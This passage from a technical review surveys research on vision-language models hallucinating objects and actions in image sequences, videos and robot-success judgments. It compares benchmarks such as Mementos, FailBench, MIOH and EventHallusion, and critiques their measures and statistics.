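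Two of these papers report F1. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (May 2024) trains LLaVA-1.5 to prefer the better of two answers that it has written itself. Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, retrained Video-LLaVA, a 2023 model, after mixing an average of the visual information into every text token. The table shows F1, in percent, without and with each method:

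| Model | Material | Objects | Behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | All | 39.3 → 46.1 | 23.0 → 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | All | 40.4 → 45.8 | 24.7 → 27.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | Daily life | 33.6 → 33.7 | 22.4 → 20.7 |
| Video-LLaVA | Robotics | 13.5 → 15.2 | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Video-LLaVA | Comics | 18.9 → 18.4 | 8.1 → 7.1 |

The object gains for LLaVA-1.5 look real. The other changes are about three points or less, roughly as much as the choice of keyword extractor can change a score. Nearly doubling LLaVA-1.5's size made little difference. Agrawal and colleagues emphasize their improvement in robotics, but Video-LLaVA's behaviour F1 fell in the other two domains. If they used the standard validation set, its overall behaviour F1 fell by about a point.

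You et al. tested somewhat newer open models in June 2025, but with different measures. They applied four correction methods to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Depending on the method, between 36% and 46% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucinated behaviour. For LLaVA-OneVision, the range was 42% to 54%. These percentages can't be converted into F1, so they don't show how the models compare with GPT-4V in 2024. The results also have no figures for the models without correction, so they don't show how much each method helped.

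### Judging whether a robot succeeded

Wang and colleagues were especially worried about robotics because researchers had begun to use vision-language models as reward functions. A reward function scores each attempt a robot makes, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model reports an action that never happened, the robot may learn the wrong behaviour. In the drawer example, GPT-4V described the outcome correctly but got the grip wrong, which would matter if the robot were supposed to learn to use the handle.

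Mementos cannot show how serious this problem is for a model acting as a judge, which only has to answer one question and can still answer correctly after describing the scene clumsily. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested this judgment directly by asking 13 models whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts had succeeded. The attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and the correct answers came from the original datasets. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, and people had staged or constructed most of the rest.

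The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a model recognizes and the share of failures it recognizes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The scores depended heavily on what a judge had to detect. On one set of deliberate mistakes, such as bad grasps and misplaced objects, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.95. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no model exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

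Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning, without a fixed procedure, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty. The model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl and labeled the attempt a success. A Mementos-style object list would miss this error, because the recording does contain an apple and a bowl. In another recording, some grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera angle, but two other angles show them on the table. The model had all three views and still reported that the gripper held the grapes.

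More reasoning did not seem to prevent errors, since Gemma-4-31B's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 12 of 30 scripted household failures in the main test and 17 in a later run.

A judge with an accuracy of 0.77 can produce bad training data when most attempts fail. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge is right 77% of the time about successes and failures alike. It will approve about 15 of the successes and about 18 of the 80 failures. More than half of the approved attempts would be failures, so a researcher who trained the robot on them would be training it to repeat its mistakes. A judge that leans towards success would approve even more failures.

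Part of the difficulty is that the decisive detail is small. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the scene that would settle the question, then judge a version of the recording cropped to that area. Its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong, and assembly remained close to chance at 0.59.

Training a model specifically to judge robots can work much better, at least on attempts similar to those in its training data. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The model receives the instruction, 10 frames and, where available, the final frames from other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts kept out of training, all with the same model of robot arm. The best score on FailBench's 300 attempts with that kind of arm was 0.78, but the recordings are different,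 so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Results from earlier specialist models suggest caution about how far this result extends. Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained to detect robot failures, and all five averaged below the general models they were built from, some slightly and others clearly. Guardian scored 0.85 on one of its own test sets but 0.60 on data from other sources, where its base model scored 0.64. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labeled 58 of 60 attempts as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes. Chen's use of balanced accuracy prevents an uneven mix of successes and failures from inflating the score in this way, but 268 attempts with one model of robot arm can't show whether RoboJev would do as well with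 a different robot.

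## How errors change when one image becomes many

The FailBench judge that reported grapes in the gripper was wrong despite having three camera views. Extra images give a model more evidence, but the model can make mistakes when combining it, and tests on single photographs can't catch those mistakes.

The evidence for an action often lies in the change between frames. A photograph of a hand on a half-open drawer could show the drawer being opened or closed. A model can tell which from two photographs, but only if it compares the drawer's position in each and keeps them in order.

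A model also has to recognize when two images show the same thing. If a man stands on the stairs in one image and a man stands by the door in a later one, the first man may have walked there, or there may be two men. Finally, the model has to match each detail to the correct image and person.

### The jersey example

In the student project *Multi-image Hallucination*, Yao, Yao and Chi of Carnegie Mellon University show how a detail can end up in the wrong place. They gave InternVL-2.5-8B, a small open model, a photo of a basketball jersey and asked for a detailed description. The model correctly reported a purple jersey with the number 23 in yellow and the word "LAKESHOW" above it.

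They then put the photo in a set of three and asked which images showed the same shirt. The model correctly described the first jersey as purple with "LAKE SHOW" on it and the third as white with "Golden State". But it wrongly described the second as a white "Golden State" jersey too, so it answered that the second and third matched.

The wrong details match the third jersey, so they probably came from there. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of adding images, because the task changed too. Describing one jersey at length may produce a more careful reading than comparing three.

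Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models the same question with and without a second image. The models had to choose between a correct caption for one image, a caption for the other image, and a caption that merged the two. Given only a photo of yellow tulips, a model chose "yellow tulips". When a photo of red roses was added, it chose "yellow tulips and red roses". In a similar case, replacing a second photo of blue irises with one of sunflowers changed the model's wrong answer to match the new photo. Park, Lee and colleagues call this cross-image information leakage.

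A repeat of the test used 500 pairs of images. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when shown one image, but with two images the probabilities it gave to the three captions centred near one third, as they would if it were guessing. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B showed the effect too, though its severity varied between models. On a related test of matching captions to images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93% on easy pairs and 57% on pairs with subtler differences, so newer models may have overcome only the simpler version of the problem.

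The usual design of these models makes some mixing likely. The tokens of all the images sit in one row, and a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from others. In the standard design, a token can draw only on tokens before it, so, as *Looking Back and Forth* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out, later images can take in information from earlier ones but not the reverse. If InternVL works this way, the tokens of the second jersey couldn't have contained anything from the third, so the mix-up must have happened later, as the model wrote its answer with all three jerseys available.

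Developers put special marker tokens around each image to keep the images separate. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) presents evidence that these markers help a model distinguish images, but information still leaks between images.

### One person's action given to another

In descriptions of events, the more serious version of this error is attributing an action to the wrong person. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of images of one scene from two viewpoints. In one example, a person in a white top points at flowers while a person in black holds a watering can. A model asked about the person in white may answer "holding a watering can".

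Their multiple-choice questions have three options: the correct description, the description of the other person (or of the same person in the other view), and "neither". This makes it possible to see where the wrong answers come from. The table gives percentages for five of the 23 models they tested:

| Model | Two people: correct | Two people: errors that took the other's details | Two views: correct | Two views: errors that took the other view's details |
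| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 22.1 | 55.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.8 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6 | 87.0 | 70.7 | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.8 | 97.9 | 59.3 | 99.2 |

If models picked between the two wrong options at random, half of their errors would use details from the other person or view. For four of the five models, the share was far higher. When GPT-4o was wrong, it usually chose "neither", rejecting a true description rather than swapping it with the other one.

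Only a quarter of the questions concern actions, and the rest are about objects, numbers and positions. It is also easier for a model to make this mistake when the other person's action is listed as an option than when it writes its own description. Still, the keyword lists in Mementos would miss such a swap.

### MIHBench: existence, count and identity

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MIHBench*, built what they describe as the first benchmark for hallucination across several images. It has 4,000 yes/no questions about objects, half with the answer yes, in three tasks:

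- Existence (2,400 questions): is a given object in all three images? The absent objects are random, popular or adversarial, as in POPE.
- Count (800 questions): do two images contain the same number of a given object? No image has more than three of them.
- Identity (800 questions): do four images show the same object? The images are frames from videos filmed while circling an object. For the "no" questions, Li and colleagues replaced one of the four views with a picture of a different kind of object, chosen to look as unlike the first as possible.

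They tested four open models. A model that guessed would get 50%, and one that answered perfectly would say yes half the time.

| Model | Existence: correct | Existence: "yes" answers | Count: correct | Count: "yes" answers | Identity: correct | Identity: "yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.6% | 30.1% | 57.8% | 10.5% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Mantis | 63.7% | 18.0% | 52.4% | 8.4% | 62.6% | 75.9% |
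| InternVL2.5 | 74.0% | 33.4% | 53.1% | 6.1% | 71.4% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 75.8% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 10.9% | 51.9% | 97.1% |

Many of these errors are omissions, so "hallucination" is a poor name for them. In the existence task, most of each model's errors were a "no" for an object that was in all three images, which means the model had overlooked it at least once. Much of this could come from misses adding up across images. A model that spots an object 80% of the time in any one image will find it in all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to 52% of the questions where "yes" was right.

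A wrong "no" in the count task is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed an object in one image or invented one in the other. Li and colleagues give an example of invention. When asked about two images separately, a model correctly found no traffic lights in the first but wrongly reported two in the second. When asked to compare the images, it again reported two in the second and also reported one in the first.

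The identity errors are in the opposite direction. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave answered yes to almost everything, even though the odd image showed a different kind of object. That task is much easier than telling two men on a staircase apart, so these models' mediocre scores suggest they would struggle to follow people through a sequence.

Li and colleagues then tested what raised the error rate, mostly using Mantis, a 2024 model and the weakest of the four in the existence and count tasks. Performance in the existence task generally fell as the number of images rose from two to six, though not at every step. In the identity task, Mantis missed the odd image more often when it came later in the set or when more matching images surrounded it. This may matter for video, where most frames look alike and a brief action may appear in only one of them. The connection is only a guess, though, because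 a different object in a set of photographs isn't the same as a small movement in a video.

They also report a correlation of 0.62 between errors on single images and errors on the same images shown together, which probably overstates the connection. Their second variable records an error in the joint answer only if the model had already made one on a single image. This definition excludes nearly all new errors that appear only in the joint answer, which are the errors one would want to count.

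Li and colleagues suspect that uneven attention causes these errors. In one example, a model overlooked a surfboard in the first of two images and gave that image less attention than the second throughout its layers. They propose evening out the attention between images.

### MIOH: 29 models under three kinds of pressure

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, by Min, Kim and colleagues, was presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It has a broader scope and tests stronger models. The benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 multiple-choice questions on four tasks: whether an object is present, how many there are, what attributes it has (such as a car's color), and where it is relative to something else.

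Each task has three reasoning patterns. Comprehensive questions are about the whole set ("Does any image contain a zebra?"), comparative questions are about differences between images, and selective questions require finding the image that fits a description. Min and colleagues also make questions harder by choosing small or partly hidden objects, choosing settings that suggest an absent object (a kitchen without a frying pan), or raising the number of images to eight.

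The 29 models averaged 36.1%. Most were small open models, and the two leading commercial ones did much better: GPT-5 scored 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.4%. The table breaks down their accuracy, in percent:

| Task | Model | Easy | Misleading setting | Hard-to-see object | More images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
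| Counting | GPT-5 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 40.0 |
| Attribute | GPT-5 | 65.8 | 62.4 | 57.0 | 45.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 57.1 | 64.3 | 47.5 |
| Position | GPT-5 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 34.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 37.6 |

Both models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. In every row, adding images lowered scores the most. On position questions, GPT-5 fell from 88.5% to 34.1%, not far above the 20 to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options.

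Across all models, selective questions were the hardest pattern, at 34.2%, and selective questions about attributes averaged 26.7%. Models often detected that a described object was somewhere in the set but couldn't identify which image contained it. With video frames, the comparable mistake would be detecting an event but failing to identify when it happened.

The supplementary material to *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* shows mistakes by the two commercial models. When asked which of four images showed a cow behind a dog, they should have answered "none of the above". One wrong answer mistook a zebra for a cow, and another chose an image with a cow and a dog in the wrong positions. Elsewhere, the models counted water goblets as wine glasses, which some people might also do. Human reviewers cut the pool of automatically generated questions from over 26,000 to about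 20,000. Counting and position questions were especially prone to faults, so some answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Min and colleagues also ran the controlled comparison that the jersey example lacks. They asked whether an object was in any of several images, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Asking separately gave clearly better results for every model they tested. Mistakes on individual images can accumulate under either method, so the difference suggests that handling the images together adds further errors. However, the joint questions in MIOH may require a model to distinguish "in all of them" from "in some", which is more than a plain yes or no.

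Asking about one image at a time is not a general solution. The 2025 leakage study had a model caption each image separately and then answer from the numbered captions, and found this ineffective. A question about what changed between two images needs both, and a caption written without reference to the question may leave out the detail that changed.

### Do object errors have the same causes?

Wang and colleagues, who built Mementos, investigated the causes of behavioural hallucination but not those of object hallucination. They reasoned that object hallucinations have much the same causes in sequences as in single images, and that behavioural hallucination is "a unique phenomenon in image sequence reasoning". They tested neither claim, but later work makes it possible to judge both.

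The claim about objects is half right, because the familiar causes of error still apply with multiple images. Across MIOH's 29 models, average accuracy on existence questions fell from 62.4% to 51.9% when the setting suggested an absent object, and to 51.5% when the object was hard to see. Both difficulties also occur in single photographs, and POPE's adversarial questions test the first.

But the stronger models lost far more from added images than from misleading settings. On existence questions, GPT-5's score fell 36 points with more images and about 3 points with a misleading setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell about 27 and 2 points, respectively.

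The drop seems too large to be explained only by a larger set giving a model more chances to make errors. If the easy questions had only two images each and errors on different images were independent, going from two images to eight would lower GPT-5's accuracy from 91.4% to about 70% (0.914⁴), not to 55.3%. This rough calculation agrees with the result of asking about images separately. Sequences add causes of object error that single images don't have, and leakage is the best documented.

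MIHBench and MIOH mostly use unrelated photographs rather than consecutive frames, which is an important limitation for studying image sequences. Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier methods for reducing hallucination across several images. In a home video, the same sofa is probably in every frame, so a model that carries it over from one frame to the next makes no mistake. But a model that carries over a drawer's position from a later frame can describe a closed drawer as open before anybody has touched it. Leakage may therefore cause fewer errors in lists of objects in video than these benchmarks suggest, and more errors in accounts of events.

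### Are invented actions peculiar to sequences?

The second claim is false if taken literally, because models readily invent actions in single photographs. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this using pictures with detailed labels of what people are doing. Models were asked about a real action and a false one with the same object. For a picture of a person holding a cup, the questions might be "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?" Because the cup is in the picture, a model can't reject the false action just by checking for a cup.

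The models answered yes far too often. LLaVA-1.5 recognized 97% of the real actions, but its precision was only 41%. Qwen2-VL-7B had 94% recall and 58% precision. These figures and the models' accuracy imply that LLaVA-1.5 accepted about 70% of the false actions and Qwen2-VL-7B about a third. Both models are old now, but their results show that this kind of error can occur without a sequence. The same models did well on POPE's questions about objects, so the gap between objects and actions that Mementos found also appears in single images.

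Other researchers had given such errors different names. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks errors in text about single images, counts a wrongly described "sleeping woman" as an attribute error and "man holding an apple" as a relationship error. Both would be behavioural hallucinations under the Mementos definitions.

One clear frame of the robot's grip would be enough to reveal even GPT-4V's mistake about the drawer handle in Mementos.

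The claim makes more sense if it covers only errors about change. A still image can show that someone is sleeping, sitting or holding something, but a single frame of someone opening a drawer, standing up or putting something down usually fits the opposite action as well. If a model writes "she is closing the drawer", the statement may be impossible to check against one photograph, but it is false for a sequence in which the gap gets wider. Errors in the order of events, the number of repetitions and whether an action was completed also depend on having more than one moment to describe. Some later benchmarks score static and temporal errors separately for this reason.

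On this reading, a Mementos behaviour score mixes errors a model could make about any photograph with errors that can occur only with a sequence, so a low score can't show which kind caused it.

### Long descriptions of single images

Strong recent models still make many mistakes when they write long descriptions of single images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had Gemini 3 Pro write long captions for 1,000 images. Annotators then corrected factual errors with as few wording changes as possible, and comparing the two versions showed exactly where each error was. The first three columns of figures are theirs; the last is calculated from them, based on 200 images of each kind.

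| Images | Average words per caption | Errors marked | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature | 148 | 69 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Charts | 197 | 192 | 41% | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 274 | 68% | 7.0 |
| Film frames | 214 | 613 | 88% | 14.3 |
| Posters | 257 | 576 | 90% | 11.2 |

Posters have the highest share of captions with an error, but captions of film frames have more errors per word. Poster captions are longer, and a caption counts as faulty whether it has one error or ten.

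The effect of length can be large. If errors occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per word, the chance that a caption of $L$ words contains at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - e^{-rL}$$

At the per-word error rate for nature images, about 3% of 15-word captions and about 69% of 500-word captions would contain an error. This difference comes only from caption length. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only approximate, but for 148-word captions it gives 29%, close to the 26% that the annotators found.

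These percentages therefore can't be compared with rates from video benchmarks unless the descriptions are of similar length and scored the same way. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 88% on film frames isn't directly comparable to the 36% to 46% that You and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-VL on image sequences, though it is about twice as high. You and colleagues counted only behaviours, while the annotators of DetailVerifyBench marked any wrong colour, number, position or piece of text in captions of more than 200 words. Spatial errors were the most common kind on film frames. The 88% also can't be converted into a Mementos precision score, which penalizes true details that the reference omits as well as errors.

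Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose images because they were likely to cause hallucinations, so even the 26% for nature images isn't an estimate for ordinary photographs.

To compare errors fairly, researchers would give one model both single frames and full sequences from the same recordings, ask for descriptions of equal length, and have people check every statement against the images. They would also separate statements about what is visible in a frame from statements about change, since only the first kind can be compared on equal terms across the two conditions.

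## How familiar objects and scenes lead models to invent actions

When a girl and a bicycle appear in the same picture, the girl is usually riding it. A model that has learned this pattern can report riding whether or not the bicycle moves. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which co-occurrence in the training data could lead to such guesses. "A person drinks coffee" is a common phrase in text, so the language model is likely to produce it whatever the images show. Captioned photographs of people with bicycles mostly show riding, so the model also learns to associate images of the two with that verb. Huang and colleagues call the resulting errors context-driven fabrication and distinguish those triggered by an object from those triggered by a scene.

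Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how an expectation can outweigh what the frames show:

$$\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{frames, setting})}{P(\text{no action}\mid\text{frames, setting})}=\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{setting})}{P(\text{no action}\mid\text{setting})}\times\frac{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{action, setting})}{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{no action, setting})}$$

Suppose people holding a cup are drinking nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. If the frames are three times as likely when the person isn't drinking, the combined odds still favour drinking by 3 to 1. If they were 30 times as likely, the combined odds would favour not drinking. Models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it suggests that invented actions should become more common as the association between object and action gets stronger, and less common as the visual evidence gets clearer. It also shows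 why ordinary footage is a poor test, since a guess based on the association is usually right there.

### A tennis court and a drawer handle

In one of two examples from Wang and colleagues, who built Mementos, a model wrongly identified a tennis court in a sequence from daily life, then described a person holding a tennis racket who appeared to be playing tennis. The researchers attribute the racket to the false tennis court, and the playing to a tendency to mention actions that usually go together.

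In the other case, the robot arm opened a drawer by pulling its side, but GPT-4V wrote that the arm appeared to grasp the handle. The model had recognized the drawer correctly, so the error did not result from misidentifying an object. Wang and colleagues attribute it to how often grabbing a handle and pulling something open occur together.

Both explanations are plausible, but a single description can't confirm either. The order of the words doesn't show which mistake came first, so the model may have mistaken the person's pose for a tennis stroke and then added the court to fit. The gripper may have been too small in the frames for GPT-4V to identify what it was holding. Wang and colleagues did not count how often the paired actions appear together in any training data.

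### Weak correlations between object and action errors

Wang and colleagues did test whether object errors and behaviour errors go together. For each model and domain, they calculated the correlation between the two, once each for recall, precision and F1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two kinds of error rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Most of the figures are between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the correlations for precision:

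| Model and input | Daily life | Robotics | Comics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V, sequential | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Gemini, sequential | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chat-UniVi, sequential | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4V, combined | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| Gemini, combined | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5, combined | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The comics figures vary the most, but with only 50 comics, two unrelated quantities can easily show a correlation of 0.25 by chance. With 450 daily life sequences, a correlation of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still small. The two scores share only about 3% of their variation (0.18 squared).

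The robotics correlations for GPT-4V and Gemini are mostly close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a robot arm performs nearly all the actions, and these models usually identify the arm correctly. That fits the drawer example, where GPT-4V correctly identified the object but got the action wrong.

Wang and colleagues say the figures support the idea that object errors contribute to behaviour errors "to some extent". The figures fit this, but they would look much the same if dark or crowded footage made both kinds of error more likely. They could also understate a real effect, because keyword matching adds noise, which weakens any correlation. And if models rarely invent tennis courts, an invented court might nearly always lead to invented tennis without changing the average much. The correlations also compare whole lists, so they can't show whether the invented action involved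 the invented object.

### Counting which actions go together

You and colleagues measured co-occurrence more directly, as part of a paper that also disturbs frames to study how errors build up and proposes a correction method. Their score for a caption pairs each hallucinated behaviour with each real one:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{h\in H}\;\sum_{r\in R}\frac{N(h,r)}{N(h)+N(r)}$$

Here $H$ is the set of hallucinated behaviours in the caption and $R$ is the set of real ones. $N(h)$ and $N(r)$ are the numbers of captions in the whole collection that mention each behaviour, and $N(h,r)$ is the number that mention both.

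Take an invented example. A caption correctly reports "run" and "wave" but hallucinates "play tennis". In the whole collection, 20 captions mention playing tennis, 60 mention running and 30 mention waving. Tennis appears with running in 16 captions and with waving in 5. The score is

$$\frac{16}{20+60}+\frac{5}{20+30}=0.2+0.1=0.3$$

A pair of behaviours contributes at most 0.5, when the two always appear together. Because the formula adds up the pairs, a caption with more behaviours tends to score higher. You et al. account for this by using comparison captions with the same number of behaviours, none of them hallucinated.

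On this score, captions that LLaVA-OneVision wrote for Mementos sequences were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 when they had no hallucinated behaviours, and above 0.4 when they did. A companion score, which pairs hallucinated behaviours with objects, was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for captions without hallucination and more spread out for the others. Its formula uses hallucinated objects, but in the paper's example the model correctly recognizes a poker game, which leads it to report people playing. It is therefore unclear whether the companion score measures the effect of false objects, as in the tennis court example, or of real ones.

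The gap in the main score is large, but its cause is less clear. You et al. seem to count co-occurrence in the model's own captions. If LLaVA-OneVision tends to add tennis whenever somebody runs, the two will co-occur more often in its captions, and the invented tennis will get a high score. Counting pairs in the training data, or in captions written by people, would avoid this circularity.

You and colleagues also report that 87% of the model's attention went to text tokens, although nearly 90% of the tokens were visual. The average text token therefore received about 60 times as much attention as the average visual token. This is consistent with a model that relies more on text than on images. But text tokens can already carry information from the images, taken in at earlier layers, and one overall percentage does not show whether attention differed between true and invented actions.

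An appendix table in the paper, titled "Model Performance Comparison", lists recall, precision and F1 for eight models. Of these 24 figures, 23 are identical to the daily-life correlations published with Mementos, which are not measures of performance. For example, the table gives GPT-4V's recall as 0.120, far below its daily-life recall for either objects or behaviours. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 appear under the name LLaVA-Video, and those for mPLUG-Owl-v2 under mPLUG-Owl-v3. This may be a clerical mistake, and the co-occurrence scores come from a separate experiment, but someone else should reproduce those scores before anyone relies on them.

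### Rare events and misleading questions

A stronger test uses footage in which the expected action is missing. Zhang and colleagues collected 400 short videos for EventHallusion and wrote 711 questions and description tasks about them. The videos are of three kinds:

- Rare throughout: the whole video shows something unusual, such as people standing in a traffic lane while a car drives along the pedestrian crossing.
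- Mixed: an ordinary event turns into an unusual one, as when a woman on a paddle board falls into the water.
- Misleading question: the video shows an ordinary event, but the question names a different common event involving the same objects.

Three annotators had to agree that an event was uncommon before Zhang and colleagues kept the video. The researchers also blurred any captions printed on the footage. They then tested eight open and three commercial models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them:

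| Model | Rare: yes/no | Rare: description | Mixed: yes/no | Mixed: description | Misleading: yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.4 | 49.5 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4V | 57.9 | 11.0 | 79.3 | 16.6 | 92.2 |
| VILA | 53.5 | 20.2 | 58.6 | 17.6 | 83.3 |
| Video-LLaVA | 30.7 | 8.3 | 57.5 | 7.3 | 41.2 |

Three people answered almost all the questions correctly, so the events were clear enough to see. Two of the models did about as well as people at recognizing the objects in the same videos but much worse on the events, so failure to recognize objects can't explain most of their errors on the events.

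Overall, GPT-4o answered 91.9% of the yes/no questions correctly but got only 48.0% of the descriptions right. The other 52% did not necessarily contain invented events, because a description also fails if it leaves out the rare event. The commercial models received just eight frames per video, which could easily miss a fall from a paddle board. GPT-4o also graded all the descriptions, including its own, and models tend to favour their own text.

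The yes/no scores have the opposite weakness. The right answer to a misleading question, which names a plausible event that did not happen, is "no". A model inclined to say "no" would do well on these questions without making much use of the images, so GPT-4o's perfect score on them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

Small open models still score poorly on the benchmark. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of task into one score and reported 49.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 40.2% for its 3-billion-parameter version, before any correction. GPT-4o's 2024 results come to about 73% when combined the same way. None of these scores is for a leading model of late 2026.

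### A watermelon that puts itself back together

Unusual events are hard to find on film, but video generators produce them readily, often by mistake. For *VideoHallu*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had five experts write 141 prompts meant to provoke violations of common sense or physics. Seven generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, each made one video per prompt, for a total of 987. The experts wrote 3,233 questions about the videos and set aside 2,433 for testing.

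In one Sora video, a watermelon explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all failed to identify the reassembly. When asked to explain the outcome, Qwen2.5-VL suggested that the bullet had missed or that the gun was a toy. Either would explain an intact watermelon but wouldn't account for the explosion. In another video, a quail suddenly turns into a rooster, and the models overlooked the change.

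Li and colleagues tested 20 versions of models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Its grades agreed with human ones on 99% of 200 sampled answers. The table shows the percentage correct for four models, with four of the 13 question types:

| Model | Counting | Recognizing things | Changes over time | Physics of motion | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 61.5 | 37.3 | 46.7 | 45.5 |
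| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8 | 65.5 | 40.9 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 51.1 | 51.4 |

The best overall score was 51.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to expectations that override the images, but the counting scores suggest there are other causes too, since a model may miscount objects simply because it counts badly. The experts also looked for content that models were likely to get wrong, which lowers every score. Estimating the effect of expectations fairly would require asking the same questions about matching videos in which the watermelon stays broken.

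Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. Video-R1, a model trained to reason about video, scored 50.8% with direct answers and 48.3% with reasoning. VideoChat-R1 improved slightly, from 44.2% to 45.3%. Both models were built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored lower than it did. Reasoning can also strengthen a false expectation. VideoChat-R1 wrongly identified a video of a feather and a rock falling as a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle.

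### Choosing false actions by their statistics

Neither benchmark measures how strongly an object or scene suggests the false action. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate this before writing the questions for *MoHallBench* (July 2026). The benchmark has 11,306 clips, averaging about eight seconds each, and 40,493 questions.

For objects and scenes, they started from Charades, a dataset of labelled videos of everyday activities at home. They first calculated how often people do a given thing with a given object. Sitting accounts for 97% of the labelled interactions with chairs. A high percentage alone can mislead, though, because people hold or take almost everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the frequency of a verb $v$ for one object $o$ with its frequency overall:

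$$\text{PMI}(o,v)=\log\frac{P(v\mid o)}{P(v)}$$

PMI is zero if the action is as common with the object as it is in general, and positive if it is more common. For sitting and chairs it is 2.52, which, with natural logarithms, means that sitting is about 12 times as common among interactions with chairs as among all interactions. The same formula works for scenes. Cooking makes up only 4% of the labelled actions in kitchens, but its PMI of 1.84 means it is about six times as common there as overall.

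A false action must be common for its object or scene, have a positive PMI, and be absent from the clip. The model answers two questions with opposite wording, such as "Does the video show sitting in a chair?" and "Does the video show no one sitting in a chair?" Chen and colleagues average the two results, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. They also test neighbouring actions by cutting out the one that usually comes before or after the action shown. For example, a clip may show a person opening a door but not closing it.

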